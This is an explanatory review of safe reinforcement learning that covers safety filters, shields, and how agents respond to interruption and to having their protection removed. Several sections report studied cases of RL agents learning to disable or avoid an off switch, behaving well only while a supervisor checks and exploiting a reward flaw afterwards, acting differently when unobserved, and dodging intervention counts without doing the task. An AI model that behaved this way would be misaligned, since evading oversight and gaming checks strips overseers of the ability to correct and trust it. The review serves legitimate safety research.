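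The experiments covered a pendulum, a quadcopter, navigation around obstacles, and managing a building's temperature and electricity costs. Without a remedy for aliasing, treating the projection as part of the environment worked clearly better than putting it inside the policy in every task except the pendulum, where the results were close. Several training runs with the projection inside the policy failed to converge. With remedies added to both, the best version with the projection inside the policy did at least as well in every task, but needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time. For most designers, treating the projection as part of the environment and adding a penalty is probably the better starting point because it is simpler.

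The penalty has to be chosen carefully because it can reduce performance. A large penalty considerably worsened performance in the pendulum task. In the navigation task, where the best route runs close to the obstacles, penalties slightly worsened the results of the algorithm with random actions.

### Reducing the number of interventions

A robot that relies on its safety filter to brake may be safe but unpleasant to work beside. Each emergency stop can also strain its motors, and recovering from it takes time. Thumm and colleagues tried to reduce the number of stops while keeping the safety guarantee.

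In a first attempt on a Safety Gym task where the robot had to press buttons, a fixed penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect on how often the filter intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent learned to prioritize avoiding interventions over everything else, and its performance collapsed. A penalty proportional to the correction, as in Markgraf's experiments, is smaller for an action slightly over the limit than for a reckless one, which may make it easier to use.

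Their own method checks the agent's whole action in advance. An action lasts for several of the filter's time steps, so it may begin safely and still trigger an emergency stop partway through. If the check predicts this, the program either tries random alternatives until one passes or looks for a safe destination close to the one the agent chose. If it finds no safe alternative, the robot carries out a neutral action such as standing still. The ordinary filter remains in place throughout.

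In Safety Gym, choosing a nearby destination greatly reduced the number of interventions but also slightly reduced reward. Random alternatives helped less, because the program often failed to find one that passed the filter. The filter prevented every collision, but it was given the exact position of each obstacle, while the agent had only its sensors. A real filter would also have to rely on sensors, and it would need a wider margin wherever one obstacle hid another.

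Thumm and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target while a person moved nearby. Both methods cut interventions to about a tenth. Random alternatives did not reduce performance this time, and nearby destinations reduced it only slightly. A Lagrangian method designed to keep interventions below a limit never learned a policy that was both effective and rarely interrupted, even after extensive tuning. When the researchers ran the trained agents on a real arm, those trained with the two methods moved more smoothly and stopped less often. The simulated person used in training followed recorded movements and so never reacted to the robot.

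## Behaviour after the protection is withdrawn

The theorem on ideal filters assumes that the agent keeps its filter at deployment, as the robot arm in the last experiment did. Other agents lose their protection when training ends, because the wall stays in the training hall, the supervisor moves on to another robot, or the filter depends on cameras that the warehouse where the robot is deployed doesn't have. The robot can then reach an open stairwell with nothing to stop it.

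### What a protected agent fails to learn

Hazard removal and interruption share a weakness here because the agent never experiences the harm with either method. If a filter brakes the warehouse robot at the edge without any penalty, the robot loses only one time step by trying. With +10 for a delivery, −1 per step and no discounting, a robot six steps from the packing table can expect a return of 10 − 6 = 4 if it carries on, or 3 if it tries the edge first. It learns to carry on, but trying the edge lowers its return by only 1, the same as bumping into a shelf. A wall around the stairs gives the same returns.

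Deleting the action can be worse, because its estimate stays at the initial value of 0. Twelve steps from the table, the best move the robot has tried is worth 10 − 12 = −2. If the designers lift the restriction, driving over the edge has the highest estimate, so a robot that always picks the highest estimate will do it immediately. A neural network may give the untried action some other value, but nothing in the training data connects that value with the danger.

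One possible remedy is to penalise the agent for every action the supervisor blocks. In Pong, agents learned from these penalties but later forgot what they had learned. Experiments with another game suggest that the penalties may also teach an agent less well than the accident itself would.

### Snake without the shield

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) used a two-player version of the computer game Snake in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. Each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors, and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting the other snake off. Before each crossing, a shield uses a model of how the opponent tends to move to calculate the risk of a collision in the next 15 steps for every corridor the snake could take. It blocks the corridors whose risk exceeds a threshold, or all but the safest if they all exceed it.

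The researchers trained four versions of an agent whose rewards encouraged it to cut off the other snake, which meant getting dangerously close. Two of them lost 100 points for each blocked action, the same penalty as for losing the game. All the shielded versions earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one, which blocked any move with a risk above 1%.

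| Protection during training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Blocks risks above 1%, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Blocks risks above 1%, with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Blocks risks above 50%, with penalty | 741 | 925 |

No agent lost through a collision while the shield was on, and the method of training made little difference. When the shield was removed, the agent trained without one won most often. Wins are an imperfect measure of safety, since a snake can also lose because its opponent eats faster. Könighofer and colleagues also paused training every 10,000 steps to count collisions over 1,000 unshielded games, and the agent trained without a shield again had the fewest.

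They expected agents trained with the unpenalised shield to do badly, because a blocked action never earns a negative reward and the agent may take it for a safe alternative. Their explanation for the penalised agents is more tentative. An unprotected snake loses 100 points when it crashes, while a shielded one loses them for a move that might have led to a crash several steps later. This gap between the penalty and the crash may make the danger harder to learn. The penalty also doesn't reflect the degree of risk. Under the strict shield, the snake loses the same 100 points for a move with a 2% risk of collision as for one that is certain to end in a collision.

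Penalties helped to some extent. With a more cautious agent, which earned more for apples and nothing for cutting off its opponent, the strict shield led to significantly fewer collisions with penalties than without them. In most of the experiments, though, shielded training produced less safe policies than unshielded training, and Könighofer and colleagues concluded that the agent also needs its shield during use. The unshielded snake learned caution by crashing, which designers can't allow with a real robot.

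### Switching the shield off gradually

Unlike the snakes, the agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) kept learning after the shield was removed. They were trained on six small grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its situation, such as crossing a grid without running out of fuel or reaching a door without meeting a patrolling robot. The shield used information about which transitions were possible, but didn't require their probabilities.

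The agents trained for 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode. Some had the shield for the first 1,000 episodes and then lost it suddenly. For others, the program gradually lowered the probability of applying the shield from 1 to 0. The figures are averages over the six tasks.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
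| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Kept throughout | 0 | 0 |

Since a working shield allows no violations, all 1,867 in the second row must come from the last 4,000 episodes. The agents therefore committed a violation in 47% of those episodes, compared with 63% for agents that never had a shield. They had evidently learned something from a thousand protected episodes, but not enough to be safe without the shield. Carr and colleagues describe them as overly reliant on it.

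Gradual withdrawal works better because the agent occasionally encounters the danger while it is still mostly protected. Suppose it proposes a forbidden action in 10% of its steps, and the shield is active 99% of the time. It then carries out a forbidden action in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1% of steps. Each one brings a negative reward, so the agent proposes such actions less often, and there may be few left to block once the shield is active only half the time. The early protection also helps the agent learn its task. In one maze of traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one survived and reached the exit after about 47.

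The agents with the gradual shield still had 27 accidents, and the method depends on such accidents. It is therefore unsuitable for a hazard that the designers won't accept even once, unless the shield is withdrawn in a simulator. Carr and colleagues recommend the method where the shield is overly conservative and some of the states it forbids are "unfortunate but not safety-critical".

### Treating an interruption as the end of the episode

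Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed a method, SAILR, for agents that will have to work without a supervisor. It needs a backup policy μ that is safe from the starting position, such as braking, though the backup doesn't have to be any good at the task. For each action a, the program estimates the risk Q̄(s, a) of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and the backup policy then takes over. It compares this with the risk of handing over immediately, and intervenes if the difference exceeds a threshold η:

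Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η

If the warehouse robot has a 30% risk of falling when it drives one more step before braking, and a 1% risk when it brakes now, the difference is 29 percentage points. Because the program compares the two risks, it doesn't intervene where the backup policy would be no safer than the agent.

When the program intervenes, the real robot brakes, but in the learning algorithm's data the episode ends at that moment with a reward of −1. All other rewards lie between 0 and 1, so ending early never benefits the agent, as with Ainsworth's emergency stops. The agent can use any ordinary learning algorithm, because the safety constraint is now part of the reward.

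The guarantee for deployment rests on a simple argument. A trained agent behaves in the same way with and without its supervisor until the supervisor would have stepped in. Triggering an intervention costs at least the penalty R compared with an action that the supervisor allows. If the policy's expected total reward in training is within ε of the best possible, it can't trigger interventions often, and so

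risk without the supervisor ≤ risk with the supervisor + ε / R

Wagener and colleagues also bound the risk while the supervisor is active. If the estimates are suitably cautious, this risk is at most the estimated risk of running the backup policy from the start, plus η / (1 − γ).

These bounds give strong assurance only if the learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy. With γ = 0.99, an agent can earn up to 100 in total. A policy that falls short of the best by 1, or 1% of that maximum, has ε = 1. With a penalty of 1, the bound then allows an extra risk of 1, so it guarantees nothing. A penalty of 100 would reduce the extra risk to 0.01 if the agent still came as close to the best policy, but it would weaken the guarantee on performance. The possible loss of reward relative to any other policy includes a term proportional to the probability that the other policy would trigger an intervention,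 and the larger penalty raises that term's multiplier from 101 to 200. The threshold must also be small, because η = 0.001 can add as much as 0.1 to the risk.

SAILR did better in simulation than one would expect from these figures. In one task, a small robot earned reward for driving fast around a circle but had to stay inside an area narrower than the circle. SAILR had fewer violations in training than three methods based on constrained reinforcement learning, and its policies were safer and earned more when they ran without the protection. In another task, a half-cheetah had to keep one of its links within a certain range of heights. SAILR reduced training violations by orders of magnitude and earned about as much after training as CPO.

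In one version of the half-cheetah experiment, the supervisor used a simple rule that predicted the link's height after the next action and reset the robot if the link would leave a slightly narrower range. The robot had no violations in training but was consistently unsafe once the supervisor was removed. The guarantee assumes that the agent always has an alternative that the supervisor would allow, and Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule probably broke this condition. If the supervisor steps in only when every available action would trigger it, an agent may do best by collecting a lot of reward before that point and accepting the penalty. Supervisors that looked several steps ahead produced policies that were consistently safe without the supervisor.

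A supervisor who grabs the warehouse robot at the last moment could therefore prevent every fall in training and still leave it with a habit of racing towards the stairs. Intervening earlier, while the robot can still brake or turn, gives it a safer habit to learn.

### Choosing the safeguards to suit the learner

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) describes a program, the *teacher*, that changes the safeguards on a learning agent, the *student*, as it learns. The teacher has a fixed set of interventions, each of which moves the student to a safe state when it gets too close to danger. The teacher doesn't need to be able to do the task. It chooses which intervention to use at each stage, and switches to the next when the student's reward is high enough and it needs rescuing rarely enough.

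The training program also uses a Lagrangian penalty to limit how often the student needs rescuing. In effect, the method counts each rescue as an accident that would have happened without the teacher. If the designers will accept an accident in 1% of episodes at deployment, they can limit rescues and accidents in training to a combined average of 0.01 per episode. A policy that stays within this limit during training will also meet the 1% limit without the teacher.

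In the researchers' version of FrozenLake, one intervention moved the student back one step whenever it came too close to a hole, and another sent it back to the start. Students that always went back to the start didn't explore enough to find the goal. Students that went back only one step found it, but their performance then levelled off because they could recover from mistakes in a way that would be impossible at deployment. The teacher tried different sequences of interventions on 30 students and found that the best one began by moving students back one step and later switched to sending them back to the start.

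In the second test, Lunar Lander, the student had to land a spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rugged ground, without sensing its distance from the surface. The interventions kept the spacecraft inside a narrow or a wide funnel above the pad. The results are averages over ten students for each method.

| Safeguards in training | Failures during training | Failure rate without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
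| None | 1,228.8 | 7.9% |
| Narrow funnel | 1.0 | 30.0% |
| Wide funnel | 3.4 | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 10.5% |

Students in the narrow funnel, the tightest protection, trained most safely but had the worst results afterwards because they never experienced large parts of the environment. Changing from the narrow funnel to the wide one removed nearly 99.9% of the training failures, but the failure rate after training was 2.6 percentage points higher than that of students with no safeguards. The same sequence also worked for students with noisy sensors, which failed in 10.5% of episodes after training, compared with 11.8% for similar students with no safeguards.

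A spacecraft that crashes in one landing out of ten is far from safe, however it learned to land. Training the teacher also carried a risk that these figures don't include, because the researchers scored each sequence by running the finished students without protection. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that designers could instead score the students with a safeguard in place, though this would underestimate their performance, or train the teacher in simulation and then use it with physical robots.

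### Hazards in unfamiliar places

Most of these tests return the agent to its training environment with the protection removed. A robot trained behind a wall will often lose the wall and also move to another building. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, studied how well learned avoidance of hazards carries over to new layouts. Their agents had an advantage over the robot behind the wall, because they could touch the hazard in training and learn from the penalty.

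Each environment was a grid of 25 squares with one square of lava and one goal. An agent trained in a limited number of layouts until it had learned them, then had one attempt at each of a set of new layouts, with no further learning. Agents that performed perfectly in training still walked into the lava in unfamiliar layouts. A standard deep Q-learning agent did so even after training in 1,000 layouts. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents in similar grids generalised perfectly, but only with 10,000 training layouts.

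Two changes significantly reduced the accidents. One was to train nine networks separately and act on the average of their estimates, so that a mistake by one network mattered less. The other was to add a blocker, which learned from the agent's accidents in training and vetoed dangerous actions in the new layouts. With more than 100 training layouts, the agent with a blocker reached the goal less often than the standard agent, possibly because the blocker was too cautious.

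Similar methods brought no significant improvement in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. In the grids, the agent touches lava one step after a wrong move, but in CoinRun it lands in the lava several steps after a bad jump and can't change course in the air. Kenton and colleagues found that disagreement among five separately trained networks helped predict accidents, so the agent could use it as a signal to call a person. But the signal helped most when the accident was only one step away and the agent had trained on just ten levels. By then the agent is already falling, so a person could rescue it only by some means the agent lacks.

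*AI Safety Gridworlds* already included this problem. In its lava test, the agent trains in one layout and then has to handle another. Leike and colleagues found that two agents that were standard in 2017 learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but struggled to reach the maximum reward in the group of problems that includes the lava test.

These results suggest, indirectly, that removing hazards from training may leave agents unprepared for them. If agents that have touched lava many times don't reliably recognise it in a new place, there is little reason to expect caution from an agent that has never touched it. More varied training helps, but not with a hazard that the designer has removed from every training layout.

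### When the agent can tell that nobody is watching

An agent may also learn when its protection applies. In Leike and colleagues' absent-supervisor test, a short route to the goal crosses a punishment square. A supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. It loses reward for crossing the square only when the supervisor is present, although the designers want it to avoid the square in every episode. Leike and colleagues compare the problem to the diesel cars that ran more cleanly when they detected an emissions test.

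*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses this test. The way around the square earns 41, while the shortcut earns 17 under supervision and 47 without it. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore take the shortcut only when it is unsupervised. More training makes this behaviour more reliable, since it is the best policy for the rewards the agent receives. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the same test for language models.

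The agent can learn this difference only if it experiences both conditions. *Parenting* (2019) describes an agent that learned from human feedback and received no signal for what it did unobserved. After a person had answered 50 questions in the supervised version of the grid, the researchers removed the supervisor. The agent's policy remained optimal in 96 of 100 trials, and in the other four it ran into a wall. This is encouraging, but it depends on the agent's observations changing little when the supervisor is absent. A dark, empty warehouse at night may look quite different from the one where a robot trained.

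### When the protection can stay

On this evidence, it is safest to leave the protection in place, which is easy when it is built into the robot, like a speed limit in the motors. Turchetta and colleagues observe that a safety controller practical enough to use after training would probably be part of the agent anyway. They give motion-capture equipment that prevents collisions as an example of protection that cannot leave the laboratory.

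A shield that calculates risks while the agent is running needs time as well as equipment. In Snake, looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but 20 steps could take about three seconds, and the slowest calculations for nearly 30 steps took minutes. Könighofer and colleagues recommend their shield only where the agent can wait if the answer is late. A factory robot with minutes between decisions could therefore use it, but a car approaching a pedestrian couldn't. The shield also needs a model of the place where the robot now works, because a map of the training hall doesn't show a stairwell in another building.

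If the protection has to be removed, the agent needs some experience of the danger before it works alone, and only a simulator can provide this without risking real harm. Supervised training can then add early interventions that carry a heavy penalty, followed by safeguards that increasingly resemble deployment conditions. Even so, the best-taught agents in Lunar Lander failed in about a tenth of their landings. If the designers won't accept even one fall, a robot with that failure rate shouldn't work near open stairs without a barrier or a working brake.

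## Whether agents learn to avoid or ignore interruption

A supervised agent can have few accidents and still learn behavior its designers don't want. If it gets less reward whenever someone stops it, it may learn to avoid the supervisor or disable the stop button. Whether this happens depends largely on how the learning algorithm uses data from interrupted steps.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, which is larger because the designers consider carrying more important. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the time it takes to go out, an attempt to fetch a box earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average. This is less than the 0.6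 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

The robot learned the wrong job, even though the reward function was correct and the person was right to step in, because its data mixed facts about the task with facts about the person's behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes to fix this is also likely to introduce a bias. Armstrong had earlier suggested giving the agent extra reward to compensate for each interruption.

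### Interruption as a temporary change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong's own remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, outside the task. When someone presses the button, the robot follows an *interruption policy*, such as backing away from an edge or standing still. In the training data, it looks as if the robot had chosen these actions itself. The policy it actually follows is

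π_θ(a | s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

where π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy. I(s) is 1 in states that call for an interruption and 0 elsewhere, and θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. At θ = 1 the button always works, and at θ = 0 it does nothing.

An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy π still approaches the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. It must not learn to seek interruptions either. A robot that loses reward at every step might seek them if being stopped ended the episode.

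A small example shows why maximising reward isn't enough. There are two states, and the discount factor is 0.5. In the first state, action *a* earns 1 and leads to the second state, while action *b* earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, *a* earns 1 again and the agent stays there, but an interruption forces it to take *b*, which earns 0. Starting in the first state, the agent can expect these returns:

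- If it always chooses *a* and nobody interrupts it, it gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.
- If it always chooses *a* and interruptions take effect at least half the time, it gets less than 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1.75. The true value is lower because this sum allows for an interruption only at the second step.
- If it always chooses *b*, it gets 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8. It never enters the second state, so nobody ever interrupts it.

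An agent that maximises reward under these interruptions will therefore choose *b*. If the interruptions then stopped for good, it would get 1.8 when it could get 2. For any θ, the interrupted policy is worth less than 2 − θ/2, so avoiding interruption is already the better choice at θ = 0.4, when interruptions take effect less than half the time.

### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions

Whether an agent learns to choose *b* depends on its update rule. Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

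r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa, another standard algorithm, doesn't take the maximum over the next actions. It moves the estimate towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning is *off-policy*, which means that it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Sarsa is *on-policy*, because it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, and in this case that includes the interruptions.

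Suppose both algorithms begin with the correct estimates for a world without interruptions. In the second state, *a* is worth 2 and *b* is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. In the first state, *a* is worth 2 and *b* is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. The agent now takes *a* in the first state, and half the time an interruption forces it to take *b* in the second state. The table shows the target towards which each rule moves its estimate for *a* in the first state.

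| Rule | Without interruption | With interruption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Sarsa | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1.75 |

With Sarsa, the estimate for *a* drops below the 1.9 for *b*, and the agent changes its behaviour. The estimate for *b* then settles at 1.8, still above the estimate for *a*. With Q-learning, nothing changes in the first state. The algorithm learns from the forced action only what *b* is worth in the second state, which is the same whether or not the agent chose it.

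Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by drawing a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the agent carried out. They call this version Safe Sarsa. If the policy favours *a* in the second state, the update again moves the estimate towards 2. They prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that ordinary Sarsa is not.

An agent that ignores interruptions isn't necessarily cautious. The same property led the Q-learning agent in the cliff-walking exercise to walk right along the edge, because its estimates ignored its own random moves. The designers want the robot in the rain to ignore interruptions, since rain is no reason to give up carrying boxes. But if a supervisor keeps pulling a robot back from open stairs, the designers would like it to learn that the stairs are dangerous. A safely interruptible robot won't learn this from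 the interruptions, so it has to learn it another way, such as from falls in a simulator.

### The limits of the theorem

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume that the agent can reach every state from every other state, which excludes irreversible accidents. A robot lying broken at the foot of the stairs can't get back to the packing table, so the proofs don't cover the case where a supervisor is most needed. The assumption fits a simulator better, because the program can put the robot back at the top of the stairs after every fall.

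The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions have to fail sometimes. Orseau and Armstrong let θ rise towards 1 during training, but slowly enough for exploration to continue. In one of their schedules, the probability that an interruption fails in a given state is c′/√n, where n is the number of visits to that state and c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, one interruption in 100 would still fail after 10,000 visits. A smaller constant makes failures rarer, but they never stop. At the square next to the stairs, each failure leaves the robot free to drive over the edge, which the designers won't accept even once.

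*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), points out that such slow schedules account for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step. In practice, θ could rise faster, though it would still have to start below 1.

If the designers set θ to 1 from the start, so that interruption never fails, the robot always follows the interruption policy on that square. Its estimates for other actions there go untested and, as with deleted actions, may make the square look better than it is. The robot won't necessarily learn to evade interruption, but the theorem no longer guarantees what it will learn.

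Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for environments where mistakes can be permanent. It applies to an idealised agent that no computer could run, and it compares the agent only with the best policy available from its current situation. A robot that has fallen down the stairs could therefore meet this standard by acting as well as possible from the bottom.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every algorithm can easily be made safely interruptible, including policy search, which adjusts the policy directly. Leike and colleagues write that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes makes them so. This gap matters because PPO and TRPO, the standard algorithms in Safety Gym, are policy-gradient methods. Scheduled interruptions are another open problem. A robot that is switched off at two o'clock every night should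 not resist, but it should first put down any box it is carrying. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to put the box down.

### How different algorithms respond to being overridden

The contrast between Q-learning and Sarsa suggests that off-policy algorithms ignore interruptions and on-policy ones adapt to them. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this rule doesn't hold in general. They add one element to the ordinary Markov decision process, a function

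P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. They call the result a *modified-action Markov decision process*. It covers interruptions, deleted actions and physical damage that makes a robot move in ways its policy didn't choose. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it also covers a supervisor who examines the agent's policy before deciding whether to let it act.

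An agent can avoid such modifications by moving to states with less oversight, for example by hiding or disabling an off switch. It can also change its policy so that it no longer triggers the supervisor, as the Road Runner agent did when it got past its blocker.

Langlois and Everitt compared four algorithms:

- *Q-learning* ignores the modifications.
- *Virtual Sarsa*, which works like Safe Sarsa, also ignores them, although it is on-policy.
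- *Empirical Sarsa*, the ordinary form, takes account of modifications in later steps but not of any change to the action it is choosing now. It may therefore avoid states with more oversight. In some environments its equations have no solution.
- *Evolution strategies* try out variations of a policy and favour those that earn the most reward. They can learn to avoid modifications in both ways.

In one experiment, the agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, but 10% of the time it got the opposite of what it chose. The reward function had a flaw that the agent could exploit. Completing the task properly earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earned 1 more in either. Before the agent did the real task, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the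 agent received a reward of −3. The last column gives the average reward implied by these rules.

| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
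| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with these policies. An agent that chose reality and always completed the task properly would have averaged 1.8. The evolution strategy scored higher by behaving well during the supervisor's check and exploiting the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low rewards, because the supervisor keeps catching them and so learns that the reward function is wrong.

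They also used an off-switch test from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The direct route to the goal passes through a square where the agent has a 50% chance of being frozen until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button on a longer route prevents this. The agent gets +50 for reaching the goal and −1 per step. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the route past the button takes 15. The direct route is then worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−100) = −30 on average, while the longer one is worth 35. After training, Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy headed for the button, but Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not.

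The results reversed in another test, where the agent could drink whisky on its way to a pile of gold. The whisky brought a small reward but made most of the agent's later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it, while the other two algorithms avoided it. An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's changes to its actions also ignores changes that result from damage. A warehouse robot trained this way might take a short cut over rough ground that bends its wheels, because its estimates assume it will still be able to steer afterwards.

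Designers can get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing separately how to record each kind of change. If the program records the action the robot executed, Q-learning treats the change as outside the task. If it records the action the robot proposed, the change becomes part of the environment, like the safety filter in Oh and colleagues' theorem, and Q-learning adapts to it. A program could therefore record the executed action when a person interrupts and the proposed action when a wheel slips. Recording the proposed action works only if the change depends only on what the agent would do in its present state, so it wouldn't work for a supervisor who tests the policy elsewhere first.

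*Discovering Agents* (2022), a later causal analysis of such problems, observes that ignoring how someone might override its decisions is generally suboptimal for an agent. Q-learning is indifferent to interruptions because its update rule ignores them. A more capable learner that found the policy with the highest reward would have a reason to account for them.

### Several agents learning together

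Agents that would each be safely interruptible alone may still learn from each other's interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for driving too close to the vehicle ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind him. Bob's car can therefore earn more by following closely, despite the small penalty. If it then snows, Adam can't slow down safely even though his brakes work, because the cars have learned to keep him from using them.

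El Mhamdi and colleagues define *dynamic safe interruptibility* to mean that agents keep exploring everything, and that what they learn from a given combination of actions doesn't depend on how often anyone interrupts them. The definition doesn't require agents to learn an optimal policy, because each agent's best policy depends on what the others do.

Q-learning agents can meet this definition if they observe everyone's actions, but not if they observe only their own. Suppose two warehouse robots meet in an aisle and earn a reward of 1 if both keep left. The second robot would always keep left, but a supervisor forces it to the right half the time, and then neither robot earns anything. If the first robot records both actions, it learns that "left, left" is worth 1 and "left, right" is worth 0, however often the supervisor steps in. If it records only its own action, it learns that keeping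 left is worth 0.5, a value that changes with the frequency of interruptions.

The solution is to signal at every step whether anyone has interrupted any of the robots, and to discard the steps where someone has. This seems to contradict Orseau and Armstrong's warning about deleting data, but it is safe as long as the decision to interrupt does not depend on the outcome of the step. If a supervisor takes over only after a robot has started to skid on a wet floor, and the program deletes those steps, the remaining data contain no skids and the robot learns that wet floors are safe. Real supervisors often react to something that has just gone wrong, so designers would have to check when each interruption began before discarding anything.

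El Mhamdi and colleagues assume in their proofs that each agent stores its estimates in a table. They expect that an agent that uses a neural network may learn too much from the states that interruptions push it into. They suggest training it more often on data from periods when nobody has interrupted it for a long time.

### Penalties and absent supervisors

Safe interruptibility concerns interruptions that override the agent's actions. If the supervisor also subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for being interrupted, even a Q-learning agent will learn to avoid interruptions. Designers may want this, as Wagener and colleagues did with SAILR, if avoiding interruptions means driving more safely. The risk is that the agent finds an easier way to avoid interruptions than driving safely.

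*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports that two algorithms, RLIF and RIFT, both learned to avoid interventions in a landing task. RIFT did so by landing successfully, but RLIF did so by staying away from the ground. A supervisor counting interventions would therefore have seen a good result from an agent that never landed. In another test, RIFT received no additional reward signal and should have kept its starting policy. But the interventions ended episodes early, and the policy shifted to avoid them until its success rate collapsed. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also warns that an agent rewarded for finishing a task may learn to avoid being stopped.

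An agent may also learn to tell whether a supervisor is present, as in Leike and colleagues' absent-supervisor test. Q-learning does not prevent this, because the supervisor's presence changes the reward. Leike and colleagues suggest inspecting the agent at random, so that it always has a reason to behave as if someone were watching.

*Parenting* avoids the problem by giving the agent no reward signal to exploit. The agent shows its supervisor pairs of actions or short recordings and learns directly from which one the supervisor prefers. The agent never took the shortcut in the 100 trials without a supervisor, even in the four where its policy was no longer optimal. In the off-switch test, it never pressed the button in 100 trials.

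These results depend on a supervisor who never prefers the wrong action. The "parent" was a program that compared the options exactly, and the grids were tiny. A tired person might approve a recording in which the robot drives out of the camera's view, and the robot would learn from that approval too.

### Training without interruptions

Removing the hazard avoids this incentive during training because nobody has to stop the agent. If the designers put a wall around the stairs, the robot may lose a time step when it bumps into the wall, and it will learn to go round. This is harmless because the designers don't need the robot to be indifferent to walls. If the stairwell is only simulated, the robot can learn to avoid the stairs without learning to avoid a person.

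*Enter the Matrix*, by Riedl and Harrison (2017), describes an agent that was interrupted only after training. The agent earned reward for staying on a blue square, and could disable the button that let a person take control of it. Nobody used the button in training, and the agent went straight to the square and earned a reward of 9,967 in a trial. After training, a person pressed the button 50 times in a trial. The agent's reward fell to 5,655, but it never disabled the button. It had not lost reward through interruption during training, and going to the button would have taken extra effort.

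Riedl and Harrison propose a way to give a supervised agent the same kind of experience. When a person takes over, the program switches the agent to a simulation in which it appears to continue its task. The real robot obeys the person, while the agent's data contain no interruption and no lost reward. The simulation must be good enough to stand in for the real task until the person hands back control.

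The agent in their experiment had finished training before anyone pressed the button. A robot that trained behind a wall but keeps learning in a supervised warehouse will collect data about interruptions from its first day there. If it uses ordinary Sarsa, it can still learn to avoid the places where people stop it. To prevent this, its designers could switch off learning at deployment or use an algorithm that leaves interruptions out of its estimates.

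## What each approach can guarantee

A wall around the stairs guarantees that the warehouse robot won't fall down them, whatever it learns and however long it trains. This guarantee requires that the designers have listed every hazard in the building and that the wall holds even if the robot drives into it at full speed.

Training in a simulator guarantees that falls do no real damage, but it does not guarantee how the trained policy will behave near real stairs.

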